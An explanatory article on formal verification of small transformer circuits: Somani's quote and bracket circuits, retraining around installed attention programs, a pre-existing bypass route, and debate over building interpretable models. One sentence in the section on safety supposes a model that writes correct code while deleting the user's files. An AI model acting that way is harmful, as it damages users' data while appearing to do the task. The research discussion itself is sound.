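In a transformer with about 8,000 weights, a solver proved all four properties for two circuits, on 128 inputs each. The quote circuit had three connections, and the circuit that chooses between a square and a curly closing bracket had six.

### Bracket matching needed all 144 heads

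Somani first looked for circuits already present in a trained model the size of GPT-2 Small. In each round, Somani used all the prompts from earlier rounds to choose a circuit, then tested it once on new prompts.

| Round | Prompts for choosing | New prompts | Quote circuit correct | Bracket circuit correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| B | 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| C | 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

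The quote circuit in round C had 17 connections and made one mistake. The bracket circuit made no mistakes, but it had 340 connections and included all 144 of the model's attention heads, so it hardly narrows down where the computation happens. Both tasks require finding the opening symbol and copying its type, so the difference must come from how training happened to spread the two behaviours over the network.

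Somani then changed the goal from finding an exact circuit to building a circuit for a fixed list of 1,280 prompts. These were all the prompts from round C, so none were left for testing the circuit on new text.

### Retraining around the installed program

The selected quote circuit used two attention heads. In each head, Somani replaced the part that determines where to attend with a short program based on token identities and positions. The replacements disturbed the model, so it needed some retraining.

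In the small model, ordinary retraining restored the right answers without using the programs. When Somani added a penalty to make the replaced heads matter, the computation moved to a later head. A stricter penalty and one more replacement kept it in the programs. At GPT-2 scale, the penalties failed. Retraining eventually gave the right answer on all 1,280 prompts, but removing both programs changed none of the answers.

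The bypass, a second way to close quotes, existed before the retraining. In the model before any replacement, removing both heads still left 1,256 of the 1,280 answers correct, while removing the whole circuit left 710, little better than guessing. Retraining extended the bypass to the remaining 24 prompts.

Somani solved this by freezing every weight outside the two program heads. The remaining adjustable weights only affect what these heads pass on, so removing the programs also removes everything that training changed, and training can't create a new bypass. The model then answered all 1,280 prompts correctly. Without the programs it again answered 1,256 correctly, so the old bypass was still there but had not grown.

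### The three-connection quote circuit

A final search found that one of the two program heads was unnecessary. The remaining circuit runs from the token embeddings through the first MLP and then one program head to the scores. It has the same outline as the quote circuit that Gao and colleagues found in a sparse model.

On a given prompt, the program's choice is fixed and the input to every LeakyReLU is on a known side of zero, so the whole circuit reduces to arithmetic with exact fractions. Checking all four properties took 67 seconds. Equivalence and invariance held on all 1,280 prompts, and each connection was necessary on 640 of them. The smallest safe change to the final vector was 0.01515, above the required 0.01.

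For equivalence, the proof adds little to running the circuit on every prompt on the list, as Somani acknowledges. The robustness result goes further because it covers infinitely many changes to the final internal vector, but it doesn't cover prompts outside the list. Somani kept one short artificial input that is not on the list and on which the circuit fails.

The proof also applies to the circuit with everything else in the model set to zero. In use, the other heads and MLPs contribute to the same final vector. The robustness result would extend to the full model if they never changed any number in that vector by more than 0.015, but this is very unlikely because those numbers typically vary by about 0.3. The full model's correct answers on the 1,280 prompts were measured and are not part of the proof.

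### From a readable circuit to a safe model

A readable circuit can still have a wrong explanation. Somani used small ReLU networks to imitate circuits from Gao and colleagues, then used a solver to compare each network with a program written to explain the circuit. The program for quotes agreed with the circuit on every example in the dataset, but the solver found a three-token input on which they disagree. For bracket counting, the solver proved that the program and the imitating network agree on every input in the bounded domain.

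A correct proof about closing quotes has almost no bearing on whether a model is safe, because a model can close every string correctly in a program that deletes the user's files. Neither project claims to show that a model is safe. Somani explicitly excludes verification of the whole model, and OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) states that large parts of the sparse models remain uninterpreted. Replying to Leo Gao's forum post about the work (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to the circuits for a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

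### Should models be built for checking?

Somani concludes from the failed searches that "we must build the object we can verify". The bracket task supports this. Six connections were enough to perform it in the tiny model, but searches of the larger model found no small exact circuit. The larger model was trained to predict web text, and nothing in that training encouraged it to keep the task in one part of the network.

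Supporters can also point to designs that lose much less performance than sparse weights do. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) lets only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP be active at a time. Given a short description of a neuron, a language model could predict whether it was active with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss. Reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 raised the loss, and offsetting that increase would take about 2.3 times as many neurons. The models are small and trained on children's stories, and their attention heads are ordinary.

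At a larger scale, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs. Just before the output, a layer splits the score of every possible word into contributions from labelled concepts and an unlabelled remainder. The performance penalty for this design stayed small and did not grow over a thousandfold range of compute. This is the best evidence against the view that interpretability must reduce performance more as models grow. But the layers that determine which concepts are present form a largely conventional transformer, so the design exposes only the last step of the computation.

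Others doubt that special models are necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control how a language model with no special training matches verbs to subjects. If ordinary circuits are already that small, improving the methods for finding them may be more worthwhile than building models that need hundreds of times more computation. However, controlling a behaviour through 100 neurons doesn't prove that nothing else contributes to it.

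Weight-sparse training takes too much compute to be practical for frontier models, as Gao and colleagues accept. Computation outside the checked part is a deeper problem, because it would remain even if sparse training needed no extra compute. Freezing the weights, as Somani does, stops training from creating new routes around the checked part but leaves existing ones in place. To prove that the full model closes quotes because of the program, somebody would have to remove the route that already handles 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, or prove a limit on its influence.
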